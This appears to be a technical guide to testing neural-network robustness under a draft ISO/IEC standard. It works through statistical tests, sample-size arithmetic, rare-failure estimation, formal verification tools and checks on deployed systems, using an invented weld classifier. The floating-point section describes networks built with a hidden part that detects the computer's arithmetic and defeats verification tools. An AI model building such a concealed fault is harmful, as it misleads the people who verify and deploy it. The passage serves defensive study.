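The draft ISO/IEC standard on statistical testing describes two main designs. One measures how far performance drops under a perturbation, and the other counts how often the network fails tests with a known expected response.

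### Measuring a performance drop

For dim light, the factory would go through these steps:

1. Choose the metric and the threshold, here accuracy and a drop of 3 points.
2. Collect labelled photographs that represent the domain under normal conditions.
3. Collect labelled photographs taken in dim light.
4. Run the same network on both sets and calculate accuracy in the same way.
5. Subtract the dim-light accuracy from the normal accuracy.

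ISO/IEC allows the two sets to differ in size and source, as long as the perturbation is the main difference between them. This can be hard to arrange. If the dim photographs came from a month of heavy-tank orders, the measured drop would include the 1.2 points that the earlier example lost to thicker plate, which are unrelated to the light.

Matched pairs avoid this problem. The factory photographs each weld at 600 lux and again at 300 lux without moving the camera. It should vary which photograph comes first, so that dirt building up on the lens doesn't always affect the dim one more. If software can imitate the dimmer light well enough, the factory needs only ordinary photographs and can generate the dim ones from them.

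| Data | What the factory collects | Correct labels | Usual design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate sets | Normal and dim photographs of different welds | Needed | Performance drop |
| Matched pairs | Each weld in normal and in dim light | Needed only to measure accuracy | Mostly counting failures, but also performance drop |
| One ordinary set | Normal photographs, which software then darkens | Needed only to measure accuracy | Either |

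### Counting failures against a known response

A team that understands a perturbation well enough to model it can write tests that the network either passes or fails. The result is the share of tests the network fails.

ISO/IEC's main example is CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). It has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple labelled examples of one skill. For the weld classifier, these could be fifty photographs of wide, obvious cracks.
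- An invariance test changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding a typing error to a product review. The network passes if its label stays the same.
- A directional expectation test changes the input so that the output should move in a known direction. If a program widens the crack in a photograph, for example, the network's confidence in "cracked" shouldn't fall.

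Invariance and directional tests don't need correct labels, because they only compare two outputs. They are forms of metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when the correct output is hard to establish. The tester takes a source input x₁, transforms it into a follow-up input x₂, and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. For the factory's rotation requirement, the relation is:

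if x₂ is x₁ rotated by up to 5 degrees, then f(x₂) = f(x₁)

The factory could run this test on every photograph from the past month without asking an inspector to label any of them.

The main difficulty is that the expected relation doesn't always hold. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, used 36 relations to run about 560,000 tests on three language models. On average 18% of the tests failed, and *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview of the method, gives failure rates of up to 80% for single relations. In one case GPT-4 changed its answer after the test program paraphrased a sentence. But when Cho and colleagues checked 937 failures by hand, only about 60% were genuine. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task, according to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes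 the test software. The models are old, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the false alarms come mostly from the ambiguity of language and would affect tests of newer models too.

Photographs are less ambiguous, since a small rotation doesn't remove a crack. But darkening might hide a hairline crack, and a change of label would then be reasonable. An inspector should therefore look at a sample of the failures before the factory compares the failure rate with its limit.

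Tests without labels also can't reveal an error that the network makes on both images. In the language study, labelled tests found more faults overall, but metamorphic tests caught 11% of the failures that labelled tests missed, so it makes sense to use both.

### How many tests a failure-rate limit requires

Suppose the factory wants evidence that fewer than 1% of photographs change their label under a small rotation. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The factory can choose n so that a network with a failure rate of p would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

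(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Passing 299 tests without a failure supports a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. For a failure rate limit of p, the number of consecutive passes needed is about 3/p, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests.

If the factory allows one failure, it has to add the probability of exactly one failure:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this for p = 0.01 is 473. With two failures allowed, it is 628. The extra tests make it more likely that a good network passes:

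| Failures allowed | Tests | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A network with half the permitted failure rate would fail the 299-test plan almost four times in five. A plan that allows two failures is better if the tests take little effort, as they do when software does the rotating.

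The factory has to set the number of allowed failures in advance. Suppose it starts with 299 tests, extends to 473 if one fails, and to 628 if a second fails. A network with a true failure rate of 1% then has three chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to about 9%.

The tests must also be independent. Ten rotations of 30 welds produce 300 images, but if the network handles one rotation of a weld correctly, it will probably handle the others too. The factory needs 299 different welds, and a weld counts as a failure if any of its rotations changes the label.

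The failure rate also depends on the mix of inputs in the test set. In its example of sorting complaints, AESIA selects equal numbers of complaints labelled true and false. This provides enough tests of the rarer kind, but the combined failure rate then applies only to an even mix, which may never occur in use. Half of the factory's test set also shows cracks, so the factory should report separate failure rates for sound and cracked welds.

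### A paired test of the weld classifier

To test network C in dim light, the factory photographs 1,000 new welds, half of them cracked, at 600 and at 300 lux.

| | Correct at 300 lux | Wrong at 300 lux |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at 600 lux | 925 | 35 |
| Wrong at 600 lux | 10 | 30 |

Accuracy falls from 96% to 93.5%, a drop of 2.5 points. Only the pairs in which one label is right and the other wrong affect the drop. If b labels become wrong, c become right and there are n pairs, then:

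drop = (b − c) / n = (35 − 10) / 1,000 = 2.5 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(45 − 0.625) / 1,000 ≈ 0.67 points

The standard error describes how much the measured drop would typically vary if the factory repeated the test with other welds. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the measured drop gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 2.5 + 1.1 = 3.6 points. In about 95% of such tests, a limit calculated this way would lie above the true drop. The result is therefore compatible with a true drop above the accepted 3 points.

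With two separate sets of 1,000 welds and the same accuracies, the upper limit would be 4.1 points. Pairing reduces the uncertainty because a weld that is difficult in any light affects both accuracies equally.

To bring the upper limit down to 3 points at the same rates, the factory would need

n = (1.645 / 0.005)² × (0.045 − 0.025²) ≈ 4,800 pairs

Even this assumes that the larger test produces the same measured drop. If the true drop is 2.5 points, the upper limit will exceed 3 by chance about half the time. About 11,000 pairs would give the factory an 80% chance of a clear pass.

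The test needs 2,400 cracked welds, half of the 4,800, and collecting them at 100 a month would take two years. To avoid that wait, the factory would have to crack welds on purpose or improve the network. If the measured drop were 1.5 points, with as many labels changing in total, the test would need only about 540 pairs. When test items are scarce, increasing the network's safety margin can be easier than running a larger test.

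Other requirements may be easier to settle with the same photographs. Suppose the network misses 36 of the 500 cracks in dim light, or 7.2%. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 9.5%, below the permitted 10%.

### A weakness in the draft's pass rule

Under the draft's rule, the system "shall" count as robust if the measured drop is lower than the threshold. Network C therefore passes, with 2.5 points against a threshold of 3, even though the data do not exclude a larger drop. (The rule literally mentions only a drop between in-domain and out-of-domain data. It presumably also covers perturbations within the domain, because the draft requires teams to test those.)

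ISO/IEC applies the same logic to failure rates. The factory's stability requirement allows up to 20 of 2,000 labels to change. A network with a true failure rate of 1% would meet this requirement more than half the time. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, the factory could accept at most 12 changed labels.

The rule also doesn't depend on how many pairs are tested. Suppose a network's true drop is 3.5 points, with 4% of labels becoming wrong and 0.5% becoming right. The measured drop would be below 3 points in about one in five tests of 1,000 pairs, but in about one in three tests of 100 pairs. A supplier with a poor network could therefore improve its chances of passing by testing fewer pairs.

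The rule is simple, and it accepts many adequate networks that a strict requirement on the upper limit would reject when data are scarce. A careful team can also set a lower threshold to leave room for error, but the draft doesn't require this margin or even an estimate of the uncertainty.

A better rule would have three outcomes. The network passes if the upper limit is below the threshold and fails if the lower limit is above it. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the team either collects more data or has a named person accept the uncertainty. Network C's drop has a lower limit of 1.4 points and an upper limit of 3.6, so its result would be undecided. A buyer could write this rule into a contract without waiting for ISO/IEC.

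### Estimating rare failures

Ordinary sampling requires many tests when failures are very rare. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. Estimating a rate that low to within about 10% takes around 10 million tests, according to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

Multilevel splitting reduces the work by dividing one rare event into several common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. Each image gets a score s, the network's highest score for a wrong label minus its score for the right one, so the network fails when s is at least 0. For random noise on one weld photograph, the method goes like this:

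1. Create 10,000 noisy versions of the photograph.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest s, and record the lowest s among them as the new level.
3. Copy these survivors until there are 10,000 images again.
4. Change the noise in each copy through many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take s below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0, then multiply the shares that survived each round.

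If five rounds each keep a tenth of the images and 30% of the images in the sixth round fail, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or 3 failures in a million.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal methods had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 safety properties. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. Ordinary sampling missed 8 of the 172, even with 10 billion samples per property. It also took about three minutes per run, compared with three seconds for splitting. For the more common violations, where ordinary sampling is dependable, the two methods gave matching estimates.

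A probability is also more informative than a yes-or-no answer. The researchers trained a network that reads handwritten digits to resist small pixel changes. The training also made it more robust to changes twice as large, but its robustness to changes three times as large began to decline after about 20 rounds.

The method stops and reports zero if its estimate falls below a preset minimum probability, so it cannot distinguish an impossible failure from an extremely rare one. Webb and colleagues warn that it may not suit systems that face an attacker. An attacker searches for one harmful input, however unlikely that input is to arise by chance.

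Later work has tried to control the error and reduce the computation needed. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turned splitting into a pass/fail test. The user sets a critical failure probability and an acceptable chance of passing a network that exceeds that probability. The program keeps as few as two noisy images and repeatedly replaces the one with the lower score. If it hasn't found a failure after a set number of replacements, the network passes.

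For a critical probability of 1 in 10 billion and a 1% chance of wrongly passing the network, the test takes at most 64 replacements. At 50 small random steps each, this requires about 3,200 runs of the network. Ordinary sampling would need about 46 billion runs for the same assurance. The guarantee assumes that the random steps make each new image practically independent of the one it came from.

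Tit and colleagues ran 225 checks on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Their statistical test passed 9 that a formal method had refuted, even with a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. They attribute this to violations that are even rarer. Such violations hardly matter if inputs arise by chance, but an attacker could exploit them.

Splitting can also report too low a probability, which is more worrying. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) compares Webb and colleagues' method with a new one that uses the network's gradient to choose better steps. On a digit-reading network with a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, the older method's estimate was far too low unless it took at least 500 steps per round, while the new method needed about 10. On ResNet18, a small network for everyday photographs, the older method returned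 zero even with generous settings, although the failure probability was about 1 in 100 million. These reference values came from long runs of the new method, so the comparison is not fully independent, but on the digits all the methods approached the same value as they took more steps.

Splitting can also overestimate failure rates. Wang and colleagues found that a classical version consistently did this for a digit-reading network. Their own version learns from examples how to measure closeness to failure, and its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller. This result probably overstates the method's advantage, because they selected the measure of closeness by comparing candidates with known answers from ordinary sampling, which a team that needs splitting usually doesn't have.

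The factory does not need splitting to check its 1% stability limit. Even a much lower limit may not require it if the limit applies to the average over all welds. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) defines robustness around an input as the probability of drawing a noisy version that changes the label. According to Tit and colleagues, the average of this probability over many inputs is fairly large because a few fragile inputs dominate it, so ordinary sampling can estimate it well.

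Splitting is more useful for claims about individual inputs, but any such estimate depends on the assumed noise. If the factory simulates independent noise in each pixel but the real camera produces stripes, an estimate of 1 in a billion is weak evidence of the real failure rate.

### Scores that only compare networks

The draft sensibly uses separability and curvature scores only to compare networks. Webb and colleagues note that one estimate of the smallest change that could alter a label, meant to be a safe minimum, is often larger than a change known to alter it. If the estimate for a weld photograph is 800 units and an attack succeeds at 500, the estimate is wrong, though it might still rank two networks correctly.

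Curvature analysis treats the network's outputs as points on a surface and measures how sharply the surface bends. ISO/IEC associates a simpler surface with greater robustness, provided the data lie on a smooth surface. Nobody can convert a curvature score into a number of missed cracks, so the factory couldn't base a threshold on how much harm it is willing to accept.

ISO/IEC also describes cross-validation, which trains a network several times on different parts of the data and tests each version on the part left out. It calls the result a rough estimate that can help compare algorithms. Cross-validation also doesn't test the network the factory will install, which is a further drawback for a release decision.

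Another score in the draft, entropy, measures how uncertain a network's predictions are. Confidences of 0.99 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.08 bits, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 1 bit. The draft treats low entropy as a sign of robustness and does not limit its use to comparisons. That seems too permissive, because a network that is 99% confident that every weld is sound has low entropy but misses every crack.

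### Results by region and combination

An average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the factory splits its 1,000 pairs by plate thickness:

| Plate | Pairs | Became wrong | Became right | Drop | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 mm | 900 | 18 | 8 | 1.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 9–12 mm | 100 | 17 | 2 | 15 points | 21.7 points |
| All | 1,000 | 35 | 10 | 2.5 points | 3.6 points |

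The overall result is undecided, but the results are clear when separated by plate thickness. Network C meets the 3-point limit on plate up to 9 millimetres and fails badly on thicker plate, perhaps because only 20 training photographs showed thick plate in dim light. The factory could release the network for thinner plate and send welds on thicker plate to an inspector while the developer collects more photographs.

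The draft requires reasons for such a division, which matters because a team could redraw the boundaries after seeing the results. For example, dividing the same welds at 5 millimetres instead of 9 would group the thick plate with a lot of thinner plate and make the drop look much smaller. The factory should therefore fix the regions before the test.

Testing smaller regions also takes more data. If the factory divided 1,000 pairs equally among the nine combinations of light and thickness, each would have about 111. At the overall rates, the upper limit in each region would be about 5.8 points, too high to confirm a 3-point limit in any of them.

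Testing each perturbation separately and in combination helps the developer find the cause of a failure. If accuracy is poor only when dim light and blur occur together, a brighter lamp may fix the problem without retraining.

### Many comparisons and repeated use of one test set

The more results a team examines, the more of them will be misleading by chance. If a good network has a 5% chance of failing each of the 18 combinations in the factory's pairwise design through bad luck, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. Repeating only the failed tests until they pass would also give a bad network extra chances to pass. The factory should decide in advance how many repeats to allow, and use new welds for them.

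Whether the team needs stricter tests depends on the claim. Suppose it tests stability in nine regions with 299 photographs each. If it claims that the failure rate is below 1% in *every* region, 299 passes in each are enough, because a network with even one bad region has at most a 5% chance of passing. If it claims robustness only for whichever regions pass, the risk is greater. With a true rate of 1% everywhere, at least one region would pass by luck 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, of the time. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of regions:

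n ≥ ln(0.05 / 9) / ln(0.99), which gives 517 photographs per region

Reusing one test set causes a similar problem. Suppose the developer retrains the network after each failed test and tests it again on the same 1,000 pairs. Each version has a true drop of 3.5 points and about a one-in-five chance of passing with a measured drop below 3. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Using the same photographs makes the results more alike, so the real chance is between 20% and 89%.

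A developer who sees which welds the network mislabels may also add similar ones to the training data, and the score can then improve more on those welds than on others. The draft has no rule about how often a team may reuse a test set or how it should handle multiple comparisons.

The factory can use one set of photographs for repeated tests during development and keep another for the release decision. Someone outside the development team should hold the release set and tell the developer only whether the network passed. If the network fails, the next version needs a new release set, so it is sensible to collect two or three at the start.

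## Proving robustness with formal methods

A statistical test samples the possible inputs, while a formal method covers a whole set of them at once. ISO/IEC divides the work into three steps:

1. Model the network as a mathematical function. For a network with fixed weights, a program can read this function from the file that stores it.
2. State the property, meaning the permitted inputs and what must be true of the output for all of them. For a stability property, ISO/IEC requires at least the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the stability expected.
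3. Run a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a proof is harder, and most users have to trust the program that produced it.

### Sound and complete methods

A method is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every property that is true. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out that completeness alone is easy to achieve. A program could search for a counterexample and report "proved" whenever it finds none. It would report every true property as proved, but also many false ones. Soundness alone is just as easy, because a program that never gives an answer never reports a false property as proved.

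Soundness matters more than completeness for a release decision, because an unsound method can wrongly report that a network is robust, while an incomplete one at worst fails to reach a result. In practice, a complete method can also fail to reach a result if it runs out of time.

### A small network worked by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

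h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = 2h₁ − h₂

ReLU units compute max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1, x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and a positive y means "cracked". The task is to prove that y is positive for every input in these ranges.

Interval arithmetic calculates a lower and upper bound at each step. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so h₁ and h₂ do too. Therefore y lies between 2 × 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1 and 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1. This range includes negative numbers, so the result is inconclusive.

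The range is too wide because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. The lowest h₁ requires x₁ = 0.9, while the highest h₂ requires x₁ = 1.1, and x₁ can't have both values at once.

But the intervals do show that both units always receive positive numbers, so we can drop the "max" and substitute:

y = 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1

The minimum is at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.6, where y = 0.1. The property therefore holds for every permitted input.

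Now suppose x₂ can go up to 0.64. The same formula gives y = −0.02 at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.64, which is a counterexample. The inputs that make y negative form a triangle covering 1/720 of the permitted area. If a tester drew 299 inputs at random, there would be about a two-in-three chance that all of them would pass.

### How the methods extend to larger networks

In the example, both units were always active. In a larger network, many units are undecided, meaning they are active for some permitted inputs and inactive for others. Each undecided unit doubles the number of possible cases, so 30 can produce about a billion cases.

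Solvers rule out many cases at once. One common approach, mixed-integer linear programming, gives each undecided unit a switch a that is either 0 or 1. If the unit's input z lies between l (negative) and u (positive), its output h must satisfy:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a to 1 forces h = z, and setting it to 0 forces h = 0. The solver then minimizes y over all inputs and switch settings. Other solvers encode the question as a logical formula and search for values that violate the property. These methods can be exact, but the problem is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the network.

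Abstract interpretation saves time by replacing the exact set of values at each layer with a simpler shape that contains it. Intervals are the simplest such shape. Better versions of the method also record how each value depends on the inputs, so they would find the minimum of 0.1 in the example. They still lose precision at undecided units. If z lies between −1 and 3, the tightest straight-line upper limit on h rises from 0 at z = −1 to 3 at z = 3, which allows h = 0.75 at z = 0, where the true value is 0. These errors can build up from layer to layer until the result is inconclusive.

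Branch-and-bound divides an inconclusive problem into smaller ones and tries a cheap method on each. In the example, interval arithmetic succeeds if we split the range of x₁ into three:

| Range of x₁ | Lowest h₁ | Highest h₂ | Lower limit on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–0.95 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.95–1.0 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1.0–1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Splitting only x₂ would never work, because the piece containing x₂ = 0.6 would still give −0.1. The choice of split can therefore determine whether a proof takes seconds or never finishes. Splitting the inputs is impractical for a photograph with a million pixels, so tools for image networks usually split on whether an undecided unit is active.

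How a network can be verified also depends on its type. ISO/IEC describes self-attention, the mechanism that relates different parts of an input to each other, as the hardest part of a transformer to verify. For recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, one approach is to train a simpler "shadow model" and verify that instead. The proof then applies to the original network only as far as the two models agree.

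### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can work on networks too large for the methods above because it doesn't analyse the network's interior. It adds random noise to many copies of a photograph, has the network label each copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the photograph only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so the share of copies given each label can't change abruptly.

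If the noise in each pixel is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability at least p (above one half), then that label wins for every photograph within a distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the developer estimates a lower limit from a sample. This makes the certificate probabilistic.

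Suppose the weld classifier labels all 10,000 noisy copies of a photograph "cracked", with σ at 20 grey levels. We can then be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9993, which gives R = 20 × 3.2 = 64. This covers a change of one grey level in each of 4,096 pixels, but it is far below the distance of 2,000 that faint noise produced in the earlier example. Using a million copies would raise R only to about 87, even if all the labels agreed.

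More noise would increase R but could hide the cracks. The certificate applies only to the voting system, so the factory would have to classify many noisy copies of every weld on the production line. If the factory certified 10,000 welds a month at 99.9% confidence, it should expect up to 10 of those certificates to be invalid.

### What current tools can prove

The best public evidence comes from a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks ranged in size from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and the average time limit for each collection of problems ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes.

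The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94%), 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. It runs branch-and-bound on a graphics processor and uses straight-line limits of the kind described above. The table shows its results on six of the 24 collections.

| Task | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filtering | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
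| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Images, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binarized networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Images, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Images, VGG16 | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The collision-avoidance problems originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within the time limit.

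A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. No tool proved any property of the much smaller traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1.

The 94% is also a poor estimate of how often a proof would succeed on the weld classifier. Almost a third of the problems came from the sentence filters, which have only 30 inputs. The organisers of some other collections removed easy problems, which biases the figure downward. Developers could also tune their tools to each collection.

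A separate experiment shows how unsolved problems can affect a comparison. Two image classifiers had to keep the correct label when every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. Each of the 10,000 test images had a time limit of 1,000 seconds.

| | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unchanged images | 83.54% | 85.37% |
| Correct and proved stable | 66.04% | 60.28% |
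| Timed out | 6.58% | 14.33% |

The experiment shows which network is easier to verify, but not which is more robust. The standard network seems more robust, but if all the unsolved properties were true, the figures would rise to 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wider one.

Simple methods can still be useful. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs a gradient attack and then calculates limits without any branching. It solved 46% of the main-track problems, including 149 of 150 on malware classification. The factory could start with a tool like this before paying for specialists.

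### When tools disagree

The correct answer is usually unknown, so when tools disagree, the organisers settle it by asking for a valid counterexample. In 2026 they recorded 1,135 incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Agate, an unfinished tool with a bug in its counterexample output, accounted for 955. α,β-CROWN had one, and five tools had none.

This procedure can't catch a false proof if nobody finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. But ACT solved 24.5% of the problems with 100 image classes, against 80% for α,β-CROWN, and had ten incorrect results or missing counterexamples elsewhere. ACT may have a better method for transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong. It is hard to tell which from the competition, because the organisers of the vision-transformer collection had removed properties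 for which they could find counterexamples. They warn that the collection may not reveal unsound tools.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months, mostly by having an AI model write the code. This is encouraging, but the same limitation applies. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, the factory should run two independently written tools on its most important properties.

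### What a proof leaves out

A proof is only as useful as the property it proves. If the weld classifier labels a cracked weld "sound", a tool may still prove that the label stays "sound" under every small change to the input. The factory should therefore prove that the output matches the inspectors' label, and the inspectors' label must also be correct.

The property may also cover far less than its name suggests. One collection in the competition concerns camera movement, but its rotations are as small as 0.00025 degrees. The factory's requirement of 5 degrees is 20,000 times as large. The collection describes each movement by the lowest and highest value of every pixel. For a 5-degree rotation, those ranges would probably be wide enough to include images of completely different welds.

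A more flexible approach uses a second network, a generator, to produce altered images and feed them to the classifier. A tool then verifies the two networks together. The developer could train the generator to add dirt to weld photographs. The proof would cover every image the generator can produce within the chosen settings, but real dirt might look different from the generated dirt.

Sentence filters have a similar problem. A program converts several rewordings of a sentence into lists of 30 numbers, and the tool checks every point in the smallest box that contains them. A new rewording can fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. A counterexample inside the box may also not match any real sentence, so the 662 counterexamples in the table don't necessarily represent 662 sentences that would fool the filter.

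### How floating-point arithmetic can invalidate a proof

Most proofs concern a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the result. In one of Szász and colleagues' examples, a computer using double precision and rounding down calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ as 0, but gets 1 if it subtracts before adding the 1.

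*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used floating-point errors to find inputs that showed two verification tools were unsound. According to Szász and colleagues, this attack works only if the tool and the installed network use different precision, while their own attack doesn't need that difference. They built networks with a hidden part that detects features of the computer's arithmetic, such as the order of additions, and changes the network's behaviour in response. Every verification tool they tested failed to give correct limits for the installed versions of these networks. More precise arithmetic in the tool wouldn't help, because the proof would still describe a different calculation from the one on the production line.

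An honest developer is unlikely to build such a network by accident. The attack is a greater concern if the factory buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust, because the installed system could contain a deliberate fault even if the proof about the mathematical model is valid.

Ordinary rounding can also matter when a result is close to the limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so they scored the tools twice. They counted 62 incorrect results or missing counterexamples when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly, and 495 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth. SobolBox, whose proofs are unsound by design, accounted for 437 of the 495, but the total for the other tools still rose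 from 7 to 58.

Under the more careful 2026 rules, a near miss within 0.0001 of violating the property still earns points but can't overturn another tool's proof. This is fair to the competitors, but it doesn't show whether the network a user has installed is safe.

The simplest precaution is to prove a stronger property than necessary. In the small example, the minimum of 0.1 is about a million times larger than typical single-precision rounding errors for numbers of that size. If the minimum were 0.0000001, the proof would offer little reassurance. A margin doesn't protect against a hidden fault, and engineers need to repeat the proof if they later change the weights or arithmetic for new hardware. Fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on rounding error, may eventually allow proofs about the calculation the installed system performs.

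### When to use proofs and when to use tests

Formal methods are most useful when the network is small, its inputs have a plain meaning and a rare failure could be disastrous. Collision avoidance meets all three conditions. Formal methods are also worth trying if the system faces attackers.

Statistical tests are better for perturbations that nobody can describe precisely, such as a new camera or real dirt. They also measure how often a failure occurs in normal use, whereas a counterexample shows only that one is possible. If a tool finds a counterexample that no camera could produce, the factory may reasonably accept that failure.

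The factory cannot prove that the weld classifier is robust for all photographs of welds, but it could check whether a loss of brightness of up to 10% would change the classification of individual photographs. Software can simulate this loss by multiplying every pixel by the same number between 0.9 and 1, so the tool has to examine only one varying quantity instead of a million. The factory would still need to test the classifier under real dim lamps.

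The developer should run an attack first, because a counterexample makes a proof attempt unnecessary. Suppose the tools prove the property for 270 of 300 new photographs, find counterexamples for 12 and reach no result for 18. The property then holds for between 90% and 96% of this sample. The factory should report both figures with the time limit, and use the lower one for the release decision. It must also allow for sampling error before applying the result to future welds.

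## Checking the integrated and deployed system

Tests before release usually run the network on the developer's computer. In the factory, the network receives images from a different camera through different software, and it runs on a small processor beside the production line. Each of these differences can change the labels the network assigns, even if nobody has retrained it. The weld figures in this section are again invented.

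### Faults around the network

Before a photograph reaches the network, software decodes the compressed file into pixels, converts the colours and shrinks the image. Systems differ in how they do this. For example, some decoders use a faster approximation of the standard calculation, and some chips convert the image to a more compact colour format and back.

*SysNoise* (2023) measured how accuracy changes when image networks are trained with one set of tools and run with others, including four decoders and 11 ways of resizing. These differences reduced image classification accuracy by up to 9.97%. Training on altered images, a common remedy for blur and noise, helped only a little. *MLModelScope* (2020) found that omitting just one step, cropping images to their centre, changed accuracy by 1.45% to 7.5%.

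The camera can cause similar problems. According to *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), nearly identical images often get different labels because devices compress images in different formats or use different chips to turn sensor readings into pictures.

Faults can also arise outside the images. If a label reaches the inspector's screen half a second late, the software may attach it to the next weld on the conveyor. The system would still pass every test on stored photographs. To find this fault, staff have to send plates with known cracks down the line and check which welds the screen marks.

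### Coarser arithmetic

Small processors often require quantization, which replaces each number in the network with the nearest of a limited set of levels. If the numbers in one layer run from −4 to 4, 8 bits give 256 levels about 0.03 apart, while 4 bits give 16 levels about 0.53 apart. If outliers stretch the range to ±40, the 8-bit levels are about 0.31 apart, and small differences between images can disappear. Developers often choose the range by running sample images through the network, so if the sample has no dim photographs, the range may suit dim welds poorly.

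A new processor or software library may also add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, as discussed earlier for floating-point proofs.

After a change of arithmetic or "technology stack", ISO/IEC recommends statistical tests to verify that the network still meets the thresholds from verification and validation. Where applicable, the tests have to cover the effects on each operation and of reordering calculations. The draft doesn't define a technology stack, but the factory should count the libraries that decode and resize images as part of it. The tests could also miss a change in which mistakes the converted network makes, because accuracy thresholds limit only the total loss.

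### Comparing the original and converted networks

The factory can look for both kinds of change with one comparison:

1. Store the camera files for a set of welds under normal and perturbed conditions. The 1,000 pairs from the release test will do, because the factory is looking for differences rather than choosing a network.
2. Run the original network on them twice. If its own labels differ between runs, some of the later differences will be noise.
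3. Run the complete converted system on the same files, from decoding to label, and repeat this after a restart.
4. Compare the labels weld by weld, and check every threshold again.
5. Trace the differences by replacing one component at a time.

| Light | Became wrong | Became right | Changed labels | Original accuracy | Converted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 lux | 9 | 7 | 16 | 96.0% | 95.8% |
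| 300 lux | 31 | 12 | 43 | 93.5% | 91.6% |

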